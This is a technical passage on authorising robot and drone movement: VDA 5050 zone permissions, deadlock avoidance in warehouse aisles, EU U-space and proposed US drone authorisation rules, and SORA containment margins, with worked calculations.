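- **EVACUATE** suits a chemical spill or a similar hazard. The robot uses its own evacuation behaviour to leave, so fleet control needs to keep a way out clear.

A zone has only one such setting, which applies whenever permission is revoked or expires, whatever the reason. If the zone at a fire door uses CONTINUE, a robot inside it will keep moving even when fleet control revokes its permission because someone has fallen in its path. Its onboard sensors then have to stop it.

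A revocation also takes effect only when the message reaches the robot. Suppose robot A has permission to enter a narrow passage, and fleet control revokes it at 10:00:00 to let robot B through from the other end. The message gets lost, and A enters at 10:00:03. If fleet control had already given the passage to B, the two would meet head-on. To prevent this, a permission stays valid until the robot acknowledges the revocation.

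The acknowledgement shows that A has received the revocation, but A may still be in the passage, so fleet control also has to check A's position before it lets B in.

If A sends no messages, fleet control can rely on an expiry time for A's permission to enter. After that time, plus an allowance for clock error, A may no longer enter. Fleet control then only has to find out whether A entered earlier, for instance from a sensor in the passage or from a worker.

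VDA 5050 is inconsistent about what a robot should report when its permission is revoked. Under the section on zones, the robot deletes its request when it receives the revocation. But under the general rules on requests, a robot already using the permission marks the request as revoked and keeps it in its status until the robot has finished stopping or leaving. If the robot deletes the request immediately, fleet control may wait for a report that never comes. The robot and fleet software suppliers need to agree on one reading before they connect their systems.

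A robot can also be inside a zone without having a request for it. When a person takes over a robot in "intervened" mode, the robot deletes all its zone requests, even if it is inside a RELEASE zone. VDA suggests that fleet control can keep tracking the robot's position.

Some fleets respond to a local hazard by stopping every robot on the site. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) proposes isolating the affected area as a "dead zone" while the other robots keep working. In the basic version, affected robots enter the zone and stop there, while a second version reroutes those that are still far enough away.

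Fleet control could do something similar under VDA 5050 by activating a set of zones that blocks the area. A blocked zone overrides any released nodes inside it, so this indirectly shortens a base. But the command can get lost like any other, so fleet control still can't assume that a robot will stay out.

### Deadlock in a shared aisle

VDA 5050 lists resolving deadlocks as a task of fleet control but does not specify how to do it, because the standard leaves out all traffic logic. This gap is serious when grants are short, because a series of grants can leave robots deadlocked even if each grant is correct on its own.

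Suppose an aisle is one robot wide and has four segments, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Robot A enters from the west and robot B from the east. Fleet control gives A segment 1 and B segment 4, both of which are free, then gives A segment 2 and B segment 3. Now A needs segment 3 and B needs segment 2, so both wait forever, although neither has broken a rule or come close to a collision. Revocation can't free the segments because the robots are standing on them. One robot has to back out under a new order.

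The Banker's algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra developed for operating systems, avoids this by checking each request against everything the participants may still need. Each participant must declare in advance the most it may claim. McGill University's *The Banker's Algorithm* defines a safe state as one in which at least one order of granting resources lets every process finish.

To test a request, the controller simulates granting it. It then looks for a participant whose remaining needs can be met from the free resources, assumes that this participant finishes and returns everything it holds, and repeats the search with the larger free amount. If every participant can finish this way, the state is safe and the controller grants the request. Otherwise, the request waits.

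For a robot, the resources are segments of aisle, and its claim is the rest of its route. The table applies the test to the aisle and adds a third robot, C, which follows A eastwards. Each row is a separate situation.

| Situation | Request | Result of the test | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is on 1, B waits outside | A asks for 2 | A still needs 3 and 4, which are free. A can finish, then B | Grant |
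| A is on 1, B waits outside | B asks for 4 | A would need 4, which B holds, and B would need 1, which A holds. Neither can finish | Wait |
| A is on 3 and has cleared 1 and 2, B waits outside | C asks for 1 | A needs only 4 and can finish, then C, then B | Grant |

The test therefore lets robots follow each other in one direction and keeps out those coming the other way. The claims must also include a place to go after the aisle, because if B waits directly outside the east end, A can't leave and the two are stuck again.

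The test can be too cautious. As NYU's *Operating Systems* (2008) notes, an unsafe state is not necessarily deadlocked, because participants may need less than they claimed. For example, a robot might leave the aisle by a side door. The test also assumes that each robot needs its whole remaining route at once, although a moving robot frees segments behind it.

In *Routing and scheduling in Multi-AGV systems based on dynamic banker algorithm*, Bobanac and Bogdan allow some unsafe states to make better use of the vehicles. They also split each route into parts, so a vehicle claims fewer segments as it progresses.

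Fleet control can instead wait for a deadlock and then resolve it. *A traffic management system for large and heterogeneous vehicles* (2026) describes software that records which vehicle is waiting for which and searches this record for circular waits. It also identifies vehicles outside a circular wait that are waiting for a vehicle in one. Resolving deadlocks after they occur avoids unnecessary refusals, but in a narrow aisle a robot then has to reverse, possibly with a load and with others queued behind it.

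### Fleets that run late

Plans for robot fleets often set the order in which robots pass each junction, but robots arrive late when they stop for people or take longer than expected to pick up loads.

One response is to make each robot wait until the robots ahead of it in the plan have finished. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) describes how an "action dependency graph" does this. Robots report each completed movement, and the system releases a new movement only once everything it depends on is complete. With a suitable plan, this is safe for any delay that eventually ends. But if a robot breaks down permanently, every robot whose next movement depends on it also stops.

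*OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines planned orders with a deadlock check and tests the result in simulation. Lanes are one-way and divided into segments with room for at least two robots each. Deadlock occurs when a ring of segments fills up. For example, eight robots can deadlock in four two-place segments around a block of shelves if the front robot in each segment needs to enter the next one.

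OpenRing checks every move that would take the last free place in a segment. It looks at where the front robot in that segment is due to go next. If the next segment is also full, it does the same for the front robot there, and so on. If this chain leads back to the start through full segments, OpenRing refuses the move. It applies the same check when the planner proposes to change a robot's route. One place in every such ring of segments therefore stays free, and the robots can keep moving.

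This test is simpler than the Banker's algorithm. Testing safety exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method works for every layout. But following a single chain is enough when segments are one-way and hold at least two robots.

OpenRing never withdraws a move after committing to it, and it immediately counts the robot as being in the new segment, before the robot has physically moved. VDA 5050's rule that fleet control must treat the base as already driven has the same effect. In both cases, late position reports can't make occupied space look free.

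If the next robot in a junction's planned order does not arrive within 10 seconds, another robot may go first. This resolves a different kind of deadlock, in which robots wait for each other to take their turns even though there is free space everywhere. In one run with a method that kept the planned order, this deadlock had stopped all 72 robots by 248 seconds.

Lin and colleagues ran each of three existing planners 42 times across eight simulated floors. In some runs, 40% of the robots stopped once for 5 to 10 seconds and the control system received its view of the floor half a second late. When robots had to keep the planned order, the planners deadlocked in 18, 37 and 25 runs, or 80 of 126 in total. With OpenRing, none of the 126 runs deadlocked.

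On the two smallest grids, more robots also completed their routes with OpenRing. Without disturbances, 49 robots per minute finished, compared with 46 when the same planner ran without the deadlock check and the time limit on orders. With the heaviest disturbances, 41 finished with OpenRing and 34 without those two features. The action dependency graph never deadlocked either, but only 16 to 18 robots per minute finished because it waited for every late robot.

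The best time limit depended on how late robots tended to be. Throughput peaked with a 5-second limit without disturbances and a 10-second limit with heavy ones. A shorter limit discarded plans that were still good, while a longer limit kept robots waiting behind a late robot.

The guarantee limits traffic. If robots may stop at any time and must never get stuck in a junction, a segment can accept only as many robots as can stand on it. A segment that has room for two robots and takes 8 seconds to cross can therefore carry at most two robots every 8 seconds, or 15 per minute. A system that relies on exact timing could send more through, but a single stop could then leave a robot stuck in the junction.

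The method's designers obtained these results in simulations, though some included realistic physics and a commercial robot model. The method's model does not cover lanes that robots use in both directions, like the aisle above. The proof guarantees only that traffic as a whole keeps moving, so an individual robot could still wait a very long time.

### Safety and security

VDA 5050 also leaves out cybersecurity measures and safety requirements. VDA leaves secure communication to the configuration of the broker, and notes that a robot cannot verify who sent it an immediate command. An attacker who can send messages through the broker could therefore stop robots by cancelling their orders, or release the same aisle to two robots from opposite ends. False permission to move is more dangerous than a blocked message, as with forged movement authorities on railways.

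Physical safety has to come from the robot itself. KIT states that robots using the interface must still comply with local safety standards. The main international standard for driverless industrial trucks, including automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots, is ISO 3691-4, which specifies safety requirements and ways to verify them (ISO, 2023).

According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the truck's brakes should work when the power fails and come on automatically if the truck loses control of its speed or steering. The truck should also begin stopping if it exceeds its rated speed. The brakes must be able to stop it within the range at which it detects people, under the conditions the manufacturer specifies, including load, slope and floor friction.

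These functions don't depend on fleet control or the wireless network. A robot typically uses a laser scanner or a bumper to detect people and obstacles. It reports in its VDA 5050 status messages whether something is in its protective field and whether an emergency stop is active. If the robot stops for a worker, it keeps its base and can continue once the worker moves away. For fleet control, the stop is only a delay, which is the kind of disturbance that Lin and colleagues simulated.

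The detection range can limit speed more strictly than the grant does. If a heavy load halves the example robot's braking deceleration to 0.5 m/s² and the robot can reliably detect people only up to 3 m away, it must drive no faster than 1.3 m/s, even if fleet control has released the whole aisle at 1.5 m/s.

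## Drone flights authorised by airspace volume and time

A drone traffic service usually authorises a flight as a series of four-dimensional volumes. Each volume is a block of airspace that the drone may occupy only between a set start time and end time. Neighbouring volumes overlap in time so that the drone can pass from one into the next.

The delivery drone from the first section flies 6 km at 15 m/s, which takes 400 seconds. Suppose it leaves at 14:00. Its operator divides the route into four volumes, each 1,500 m long, and allows for the drone running up to 30 seconds early or late.

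| Volume | Stretch of route | Planned passage | Reserved time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,500 m | 14:00:00 to 14:01:40 | 14:00:00 to 14:02:10 |
| 2 | 1,500 to 3,000 m | 14:01:40 to 14:03:20 | 14:01:10 to 14:03:50 |
| 3 | 3,000 to 4,500 m | 14:03:20 to 14:05:00 | 14:02:50 to 14:05:30 |
| 4 | 4,500 to 6,000 m | 14:05:00 to 14:06:40 | 14:04:30 to 14:07:10 |

Reserving the whole corridor until 14:07:10 would take up nearly three times as much airspace, measured in metres of corridor multiplied by seconds.

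Because each volume has an end time, a drone can break the terms of its grant by staying where it is, whereas a stopped train normally remains within its authority. If this drone reaches the edge of the railway yard on schedule, it can hover there for only 30 seconds before volume 1 closes.

### Approval of an area, a flight and a change

The European Union has applied common rules to such flights since January 2023. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* allows a member state to designate "U-space airspace", where drones may fly only with the support of certain digital services. The state first assesses the risks, then sets the equipment requirements and flight conditions. Certified companies called U-space service providers run the services and act as controllers.

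An operator may need several permissions before and during a flight.

| Permission | Who gives it | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of the airspace | Member state | An area and the conditions for using it | When the state changes it |
| Operational authorisation, if the type of flight needs one | National aviation authority | An operator's type of operation | On the authority's terms |
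| Flight authorisation | U-space service provider | The volumes of one flight | At its time limit, or on withdrawal |
| Activation | U-space service provider | The start of that flight | When the operator ends the flight |
| Change in flight | U-space service provider | New volumes or times for a drone already in the air | With the flight authorisation |

The first two are standing approvals, and neither allows a particular drone to take off. The operational authorisation depends partly on an assessment of the risk to people on the ground, which the next section covers.

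### From request to landing

Before each flight, the operator sends its provider a request containing the planned volumes, the drone's serial number and endurance, and the emergency procedure for a lost control link. In its guidance, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, calls for times that allow for the flight's uncertainties, such as the earliest possible entry and the latest possible exit. The 30-second allowances in the example cover these uncertainties.

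The provider enlarges the planned volumes by a deviation threshold that the member state sets. It rejects the request if the enlarged volumes overlap in both space and time with an already authorised flight, so two drones can use the same volume at different times. It also rejects the request if the airspace has reached its maximum capacity or the route crosses a no-fly zone.

Under EASA's guidance, the conflict check also covers the contingency measures in the request, such as alternative routes and emergency landing sites, so the provider's approval includes them. If the delivery drone's fallback is to return along the canal, the canal must also be free for the return.

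Special operations, such as police and rescue flights, have priority, and a provider may change or withdraw an ordinary flight's authorisation to make room for one. If flights have equal priority, the one requested first takes precedence. A provider that refuses a request should explain why, and may suggest another route or start time.

Acceptance reserves the volumes but does not permit take-off. When the drone is ready, the operator asks the provider to activate the authorisation. The provider then makes a final check for new airspace restrictions, unsuitable weather, higher-priority flights, crewed aircraft in an emergency, and nearby drones that have strayed from their own authorisations. ASTM F3548, an industry standard for cooperation between providers of drone traffic services, requires the provider to confirm activation within 5 seconds in 95% of cases.

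If the operator never requests activation, the provider should withdraw the authorisation once the latest possible start time has passed, so a cancelled delivery does not leave airspace reserved for long.

During the flight, the provider keeps checking the authorisation against new restrictions and reports of crewed aircraft, and it can change or withdraw the authorisation. But under EASA's guidance, the provider may not instruct a drone to climb or hold, and the operator decides whether to end an active flight. If the provider withdraws the authorisation, the operator must carry out its contingency plan.

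The provider should ask the operator to acknowledge any change. Until it receives an answer, a cautious provider would keep both the old and new volumes clear, as under VDA's rule for withdrawn zone permissions.

### Nonconforming and contingent flights

Each member state may require conformance monitoring as an additional service. The provider matches a drone to its activated authorisation and checks whether the drone's reported position is within the authorised volumes and deviation thresholds. Under EASA's guidance, providers should confirm a non-conformance when the drone is outside them for more than 5% of the time. A drone still flying after its authorisation expires is also non-conforming, because its path may no longer be free of other traffic.

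Suppose a headwind slows the delivery drone to 10 m/s. When volume 1 closes at 14:02:10, the drone has flown 1,300 m and is still inside it. The drone is exactly on its planned path but late, and it becomes non-conforming once it has used up the permitted deviation.

The provider should alert the operator within 5 seconds of detecting this, at least 99% of the time. It also alerts nearby operators, other providers and air traffic control. These alerts help others keep clear, but they do not control the drone, so the operator still needs the onboard limits described in the next section.

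ASTM F3548 gives each flight a status that providers share. An accepted flight becomes "activated", then "nonconforming" if it leaves its volumes, and "contingent" if the operator cannot restore conformance. Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, simulated this process with a grace period of 60 seconds for the operator to make a new plan and get it through a conflict check. Otherwise, the operator must declare a contingency and may have to end the flight early.

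The late drone's new plan could keep the same route with later times. Without a new plan, the drone would cover the last 200 m of volume 1 in 20 seconds and be back within its approved times as it entered volume 2. It would fall outside them again at 14:03:50, when volume 2 closes, with 700 m of that volume still to fly.

### Whole flights and missions in stages

The European rules approve a flight as a whole. Activation is the only planned gate, and it authorises the drone to fly through every volume from take-off to landing, so the drone does not need a new confirmation to cross from one volume to the next. In VDA's terms, the entire route becomes the base at take-off, and there is no horizon. Even a delivery round with several landings needs only one activation, before the first take-off.

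The provider's continuous checks do some of what gates would do, but a new restriction protects others only if the message about it reaches the drone's operator. Without that message, the operator still has permission for the remaining volumes, whereas a train that receives no message stops at the end of its authority.

EASA's guidance limits this risk when the provider itself fails. Operators should then end their flights safely as soon as possible, unless they have shown the aviation authority that continuing would not endanger others. EASA recommends that providers announce a degraded service within 30 seconds, during which the delivery drone travels 450 m.

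An operator could still build a staged mission from these rules. EASA's guidance lets a provider update an active authorisation at the operator's request, as long as the update creates no new conflict. The delivery operator could first request only the canal, with enough time to hover at the edge of the yard and return, and then request the yard during the flight. If the provider refused, the drone could return under the original authorisation, which would remain valid.

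The disadvantage is that another operator could reserve the yard first, since an extension has no priority over a new request. The drone's operator would also have to request the extension early enough to cover the renewal distance explained in the first section. For most deliveries, approval of the whole route is simpler. Approval in stages makes more sense where a later part of the route depends on something that nobody can check before take-off.

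A provider may also update the authorisation during flight so that a drone can hover or circle while it waits without becoming non-conforming. The operator should arrange this before the current volume closes.

### The proposed American rule

In the United States, drone pilots request access to controlled airspace below 400 feet (about 120 m) through a system called LAANC, according to *Towards Engineering Fair and Equitable Software Systems for Managing Low-Altitude Airspace Authorizations* (2024). Routine flights beyond the pilot's sight have depended on case-by-case exemptions. The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, would replace those exemptions with general rules.

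*FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the proposal also covers the outside companies that support such flights. These data service providers would check planned flights for conflicts and monitor whether drones keep to their plans, much like U-space service providers.

The FAA had not yet issued the final rule when AVweb, an aviation news site, reported on the proposal's progress. The rule had been under White House review since 10 July 2026, and the FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue it.

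Much of the dispute concerns aircraft outside the system. A conflict check cannot separate a drone from an aircraft that never filed a plan, so the FAA has to decide which must avoid the other. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to give way to a drone, except around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the comments in the first consultation addressed these right-of-way rules, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

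Traffic management of this kind also clears a planned flight before departure and then monitors it (Sabet, 2026, *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*). Like the European system, it does not by itself release a mission in stages.

### Smaller volumes from better predictions

A drone can easily stay inside a large volume of airspace, but reserving that volume keeps other drones out. *Leveraging UAV Autonomy for Minimum 4D Flight Authorization Volumes* (2026) calculates the smallest chain of volumes that an autonomous drone needs to request. Vitale, Grigoriou and colleagues reason that software flies more predictably than a human pilot, so an operator can forecast the drone's position and reserve less space around it.

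The calculation starts with a list of waypoints. A planning program chooses the forces that will bring the drone to each waypoint quickly, within limits on force and speed. A motion model then predicts the flight one second at a time:

next state = A × current state + B × force + random disturbance

The state consists of the drone's position and velocity. The matrix A advances the drone's position by one second of travel and reduces its velocity by 10% to account for air resistance. B converts force into a change in velocity. The normally distributed random disturbance represents wind and model errors.

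Each disturbance changes the velocity as well as the position, so its effect carries over into later seconds. Vitale and colleagues add up these effects to get the variance of the drone's horizontal position. They then draw a circle around the predicted position that should contain the drone with 95% probability. Its radius is:

r = √(5.99 × variance)

The factor 5.99 comes from the chi-squared distribution for two dimensions. With the simulation values, the radius is about 0.8 m one second after a known starting position, 9 m after five seconds and 22 m after ten.

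The second step covers the circles with rectangular blocks, so that every circle lies fully inside at least one block. An optimisation program chooses each block's size, position and times, and whether to turn it by 45 degrees. The blocks extend up to the ceiling of the U-space airspace, so only their ground area matters. The program minimises the sum of each block's area multiplied by the number of seconds it covers. For example, a 100 m by 400 m block that covers 60 seconds counts as 2.4 million square metre-seconds.

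Without further limits, the program could cut the flight into a tiny block for each second. Vitale and colleagues therefore require each block to last at least 60 seconds and to overlap the next by at least 20 seconds. They repeat the optimisation with more blocks until the total stops falling. The operator runs the calculation before take-off, so it does not have to run in real time.

They compared the method with a simple rule that divides the flight into equal periods and reserves a fixed 300 m around the predicted path.

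| Simulated mission | Length and duration | Reduction in reserved airspace and time |
|---|---|---|
| Transit between waypoints at 7 m/s | About 2 km, 3 minutes 20 seconds | 17.3% |
| Circular monitoring flight with stops to hover | Just under 2 km, almost 4 minutes | 25.1% |

The optimised requests needed no more blocks than the simple rule. But the savings depend on the 300 m figure and would have been smaller against a narrower fixed rule. The comparison also leaves out the extra buffer that U-space rules add to each volume.

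### Why 95% per second is not 95% per flight

The 95% in this method applies to each second separately. If 1,000 drones flew the same mission, about 50 would be outside their circles at any given second. Different drones would be outside at different times, so many more than 50 would leave their circles at some point.

The transit flight lasts about 200 seconds. If the drone's deviations from its path were independent from one second to the next, its chance of staying inside every circle would be 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. But a drone that is 10 m off its path now will probably be about 10 m off a second later, so the true chance is somewhere between 1 in 28,500 and 95%.

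EASA's 95% standard is a share of flight time, so a 200-second flight could spend up to 10 seconds outside its volumes and still meet it. If drones have a 5% probability of being outside their circles at each second, they spend 5% of the time outside on average, but a single flight could spend no time outside or much more than 5%.

A drone that leaves a circle can still be inside the reserved airspace, because each block covers many circles and is usually larger than any of them. Vitale and colleagues simulated 10,000 flights along one leg of the transit mission. About 5% were outside the circle at any given second, but about 0.08%, or 8 flights, went beyond the reserved block, and they stayed close to its edge.

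This is a good result for the blocks, but the test was limited. It covered one leg, and a drone has more chances to stray over a complete flight. The simulated drones also followed the same motion model that produced the circles, so the test mainly confirms the calculation. The model treats each second's disturbance as independent of the last, but real wind can push a drone the same way for minutes. However, a real autopilot would correct the drone's course, which the simulated drones did not do. Flight tests would be needed to determine which effect is larger.

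### Replanning when many others are replanning

Tighter volumes leave less room for delay, so more flights may need a new authorisation while airborne. Jessen, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, simulated such a request arriving at a busy moment, with two service providers and a shared directory of planned flights. A new airspace restriction, such as one for a VIP visit, forced 40 flights that had not yet departed to replan. At the same time, a drone in the air fell out of conformance and needed a new plan within 60 seconds.

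When the 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the 95th-percentile time for a conflict check was close to 30 seconds. The check alone could use up half of the airborne drone's grace period, and the operator also has to compute a new route, accept it and send it to the drone. At its normal 15 m/s, the delivery drone would fly 450 m during the check.

Most of the delay comes from a race between providers. Suppose provider A and provider B each want to add a flight:

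1. A reads the current list of flights from the directory, with a version number for each, and starts its conflict check.
2. B reads the same list, finishes first and adds its flight.
3. A finds no conflict and submits its flight, but its list is now out of date.
4. The directory rejects the submission, and A has to read the new list and check again.

This procedure prevents providers from approving flights based on an old list. But A has to repeat its work even if B's flight is nowhere near A's. More requests cause more repeats, which make each check longer and give other providers more time to interrupt it. In the simulation, a provider could try up to five times per flight.

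The 30-second figure comes from one scenario on one computer, and other software could be faster or slower. The race follows from the procedure, so faster computers would only change when it becomes a problem. Jessen suggests that providers need a way to coordinate their submissions or give some of them priority. A drone in the air with 60 seconds left has a stronger claim to priority than one on the ground, which can wait.

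The provider with the faster connection is also more likely to win the race. Jessen followed one of the first provider's flights that the system always rejected under normal conditions. The system accepted this flight more often as the simulation slowed the second provider's connection to the directory.

The two flights in a race need not conflict directly. Suppose flight P conflicts with Q, and Q conflicts with R, but P and R never come near each other. If P's request arrives first, the system rejects Q and can authorise R. If P's connection is slow and Q's request arrives first, the system rejects both P and R. The speed of P's connection thus decides whether R can fly.

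This is hard to reconcile with EASA's guidance, under which no provider or operator should have a systematic advantage when conflicting requests arrive almost together. The guidance allows providers to choose between such requests at random. They could, for instance, collect requests for two seconds before choosing, so that a connection a few milliseconds faster would bring no benefit. The delay would be small compared with the 30 seconds that checks took in the simulation.

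Some problems arise too quickly for a new authorisation to be issued. Sabet cites a delayed landing pad and a drone that has to break off its approach. Nearby drones could settle such conflicts by radio, with one proposing to give way and another committing to pass. These commitments expire soon, so a drone that loses contact does not rely on an old agreement. In Sabet's tests, which combined real flights with simulation, the radio exchange was workable at low to moderate traffic density. In denser traffic, the drones increasingly had to fall back on more cautious behaviour.

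### Automated decisions at the entrance to a zone

A conflict check establishes that a volume is free, but not that a particular drone is fit to fly there. The University of Notre Dame's *TC1-Automated Permission Authorization Requests* describes a project to automate the decision about fitness. When a drone requests entry to a controlled zone, software would almost immediately admit it, refuse it or admit it on probation, and give an explanation.

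The software would base its decision on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the drone can fly safely under the current conditions. Writing one by hand for each request would take too long. In *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces*, Hunter, Gohar and colleagues (2025) therefore treat drones as a product family. They analyse the hazards, list how drones and flights differ, and write one safety case with variable parts. Software then fills in those parts for a specific drone. In a case study, they used the method to produce safety cases for particular flights.

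Part of the evidence would come from the drone's own record. After a drone leaves the zone, software would search its flight logs for anomalies and update the record, and the next decision would take that record into account. The project plans to encrypt the records and use a blockchain to prevent tampering.

Probation would suit a drone with a short or mixed record. The controller could admit it with extra constraints or monitoring instead of refusing it. For example, the delivery drone might have to fly below 10 m/s and report its position every second. If its logs showed no problems, the controller could drop these conditions for a later flight.

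This would release authority in stages between flights rather than during them. Confirmation would come from the logs after landing, when there is time to examine them. That would not help a controller decide whether a drone hovering at the edge of the railway yard should continue. The university's project description gives plans but no results, so it is still unclear how well a drone's record predicts its next flight.

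## Keeping a drone within its area, height and speed limits

To enforce a written height limit, the operator has to store it on the aircraft, leave a margin beyond it and fit a means of ending the flight if the drone crosses that margin.

European aviation authorities judge these precautions with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of regulators. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) brought SORA version 2.5 into EU guidance. The British version is the CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*. The CAA's *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (2026) changed parts of it on 1 October 2026. The British requirements below predate that change unless stated otherwise.

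An operator uses the SORA to apply for an operational authorisation. The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

### The flight area and its margins

The SORA divides the space around a planned flight into four areas.

| Area | Purpose | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography ("flight volume" in Britain) | Normal flight, including any planned hovering or circling | The drone follows its standard procedures |
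| Contingency volume | A margin around the flight geography | The drone returns to the flight geography or lands safely |
| Ground risk buffer | A strip of ground around the contingency volume | A drone that has left the contingency volume should come down here |
| Adjacent ground area | Ground that a runaway drone could reach | The operator may not plan flights here |

The flight geography and the contingency volume together form the operational volume. The authorisation volumes in the previous section mainly keep drones away from other aircraft, while the ground risk buffer protects people on the ground.

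Entering the contingency volume is always an abnormal event, even if the drone turns back within a second. If the drone approaches the volume's outer edge, the CAA requires the crew to start emergency procedures before the drone crosses it.

### Calculating the contingency margin

FOCA's *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator, gives a formula for the width of the contingency volume. FOCA wrote the guidance for the older SORA 2.0 and took the method from the German regulator. For a multirotor drone that stops and hovers, the formula is:

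margin = position errors + v·t + v²/(2·g·tan θ)

The position errors are 3 m for satellite navigation, 3 m for holding position and 1 m for the map. The reaction time t is commonly 1 s if a pilot triggers the manoeuvre. The last term is the braking distance from the stopping rule. A multirotor brakes by tilting backwards, and a tilt of θ gives a deceleration of g·tan θ, where g is 9.81 m/s².

In FOCA's example, a drone flies at 10 m/s and tilts by 45 degrees. The total margin of 22.1 m consists of 7 m for position errors, 10 m for reaction and 5.1 m for braking.

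A drone that tilts 45 degrees to stop is braking hard. The delivery drone from the first section brakes at 3 m/s², a tilt of about 17 degrees, so it needs a wider margin. Suppose its 100 m corridor has to contain the whole operational volume, with a margin on each side.

| Speed limit | Position errors | Reaction | Braking | Margin on each side | Width left for normal flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
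| 15 m/s | 7 m | 15 m | 37.5 m | 59.5 m | None |
| 10 m/s | 7 m | 10 m | 16.7 m | 33.7 m | 33 m |
| 5 m/s | 7 m | 5 m | 4.2 m | 16.2 m | 68 m |

At 15 m/s, the two margins take up 119 m, so the drone can't use the corridor. An automatic reaction in 0.5 s would reduce each margin to 52 m, which is still too wide. A limit of 10 m/s makes the corridor usable but adds 200 seconds to the 6 km flight.

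The calculation assumes that the drone heads straight for the side of the corridor at full speed. This is pessimistic for a drone that normally flies parallel to the side, and FOCA accepts other calculations if the operator can justify them. FOCA also offers a simpler rule, a margin of ten seconds of flight at cruise speed, but at 15 m/s that is 150 m.

The operator can use a lower speed in the calculation only if the drone can't exceed it. FOCA accepts the top speed of a flight mode if the manufacturer has hard-coded it, but an instruction to the pilot to fly slowly would not be enough.

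Under the revised British rules, an operator can also obtain a lower ground risk class by limiting the drone's speed through software or mechanically, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA*. The earlier rules used the highest speed the drone was capable of. Under their table, a 1 m drone capable of 30 m/s fell into class 6 over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, while one limited by design to 25 m/s fell into class 5.

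### The margin above and the buffer below

The ceiling needs a margin as well. For a multirotor, FOCA adds the height sensor's error, the climb during the reaction time and the height the drone would gain if all its forward speed turned into climb, which is v²/(2g). If the delivery drone has a 60 m ceiling, a sensor error of 1 m and a maximum climb rate of 5 m/s, its operational volume must extend to 77.5 m when it flies at 15 m/s.

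The height of the operational volume then helps determine the width of the ground risk buffer. Under the simplest rule, the buffer is as wide as the volume is high. FOCA's version adds half the drone's width, which gives a buffer of 78 m for a drone 1 m wide.

For a multirotor, the operator may instead calculate how far the drone would travel while falling from height h without power:

buffer = v·√(2h/g) + half the drone's width

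This gives 60 m at 15 m/s. At 10 m/s the operational volume is also slightly lower, and the buffer shrinks to 39 m.

A parachute softens the impact but can require a larger buffer. If it opens after 1 s and the drone then sinks at 5 m/s in an 8 m/s wind, the drone can travel 139 m before it lands.

These margins also determine where the drone can wait at a gate. The hovering point has to be inside the flight geography, with the contingency volume and the ground risk buffer beyond it. At the railway yard, a drone arriving at 15 m/s needs about 60 m for the contingency volume and another 60 m for the buffer, so it should hover about 120 m before the edge of the yard. If it hovers at the edge, a failure could drop it among the workers before the controller has confirmed that the yard is clear.

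### How reliable containment has to be

Containment can be low, medium or high. The required level depends on the drone's size and speed, the people in the adjacent area and the flight's specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL). The SAIL runs from I to VI and combines the risks on the ground and in the air. A higher SAIL requires more evidence that the operation will stay under control.

To find the adjacent area, the operator calculates how far the drone could fly in three minutes at its maximum speed. The CAA sets a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km for this distance. A drone capable of 20 m/s could cover 3.6 km, so its operator has to use the 5 km minimum.

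EASA sets these levels for a drone up to 1 m across with a top speed below 25 m/s:

| Largest outdoor crowd within 1 km | SAIL I and II | SAIL III | SAIL IV to VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40,000 people | Low | Low | Low |
| 40,000 to 400,000 people | Medium | Low | Low |
| Over 400,000 people | High | Medium | Low |

The first row also requires an average population density below 50,000 people per square kilometre in the adjacent area. The required level falls as the SAIL rises, because the operator has already had to show that a high-SAIL operation is unlikely to go out of control.

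CAA's *COR*, the containment part of the British rules, defined the levels as follows before the October revision:

| Requirement | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the operational volume | No probable single failure causes an exit, or fewer than one exit per 1,000 flight hours | As for low | No remote single failure causes an exit, or fewer than one exit per 10,000 flight hours |
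| Staying in the ground risk buffer | No separate requirement | No single failure causes an exit | As for medium |
| Ending the flight after an exit | Immediately | Immediately | Immediately |
| Testing the emergency procedures | A test | A flight test or a validated simulation | As for medium, with continuing CAA oversight |

A "probable" failure is expected to occur at least once in the working life of a single drone system. A "remote" failure is unlikely in one drone's life but is expected to occur several times across all drones of that type.

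A company that makes 1,000 outbound flights a day, each lasting 400 seconds, accumulates 111 flight hours a day. At one exit per 1,000 hours, one of its drones would leave its operational volume about every nine days, or about every 90 days at the high level. Most of these drones should still come down inside the ground risk buffer.

Unmanned Airspace reports that the revised rules let operators declare that they meet the low level, and require only an agreed basis for compliance at the medium level. The rules also recognise industry standards for flight termination systems and geocaging.

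A flight termination system forces the drone down, for example by cutting power to the motors. FOCA requires the system's trigger to be independent of the autopilot, because an autopilot fault could otherwise disable the trigger too. The CAA also accepts an independent emergency flight controller, a tether, or a monitor that acts when a critical function such as navigation fails.

FOCA assumes that an ordinary commercial drone fails once per 100 flight hours unless the operator has better data. If every failure would carry the drone out of its operational volume, an independent system would have to stop more than 99 of every 100 failing drones to meet the high level. It would also have to act inside the contingency volume, because an exit still counts even if the system then protects the ground beyond the buffer.

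### Runtime assurance

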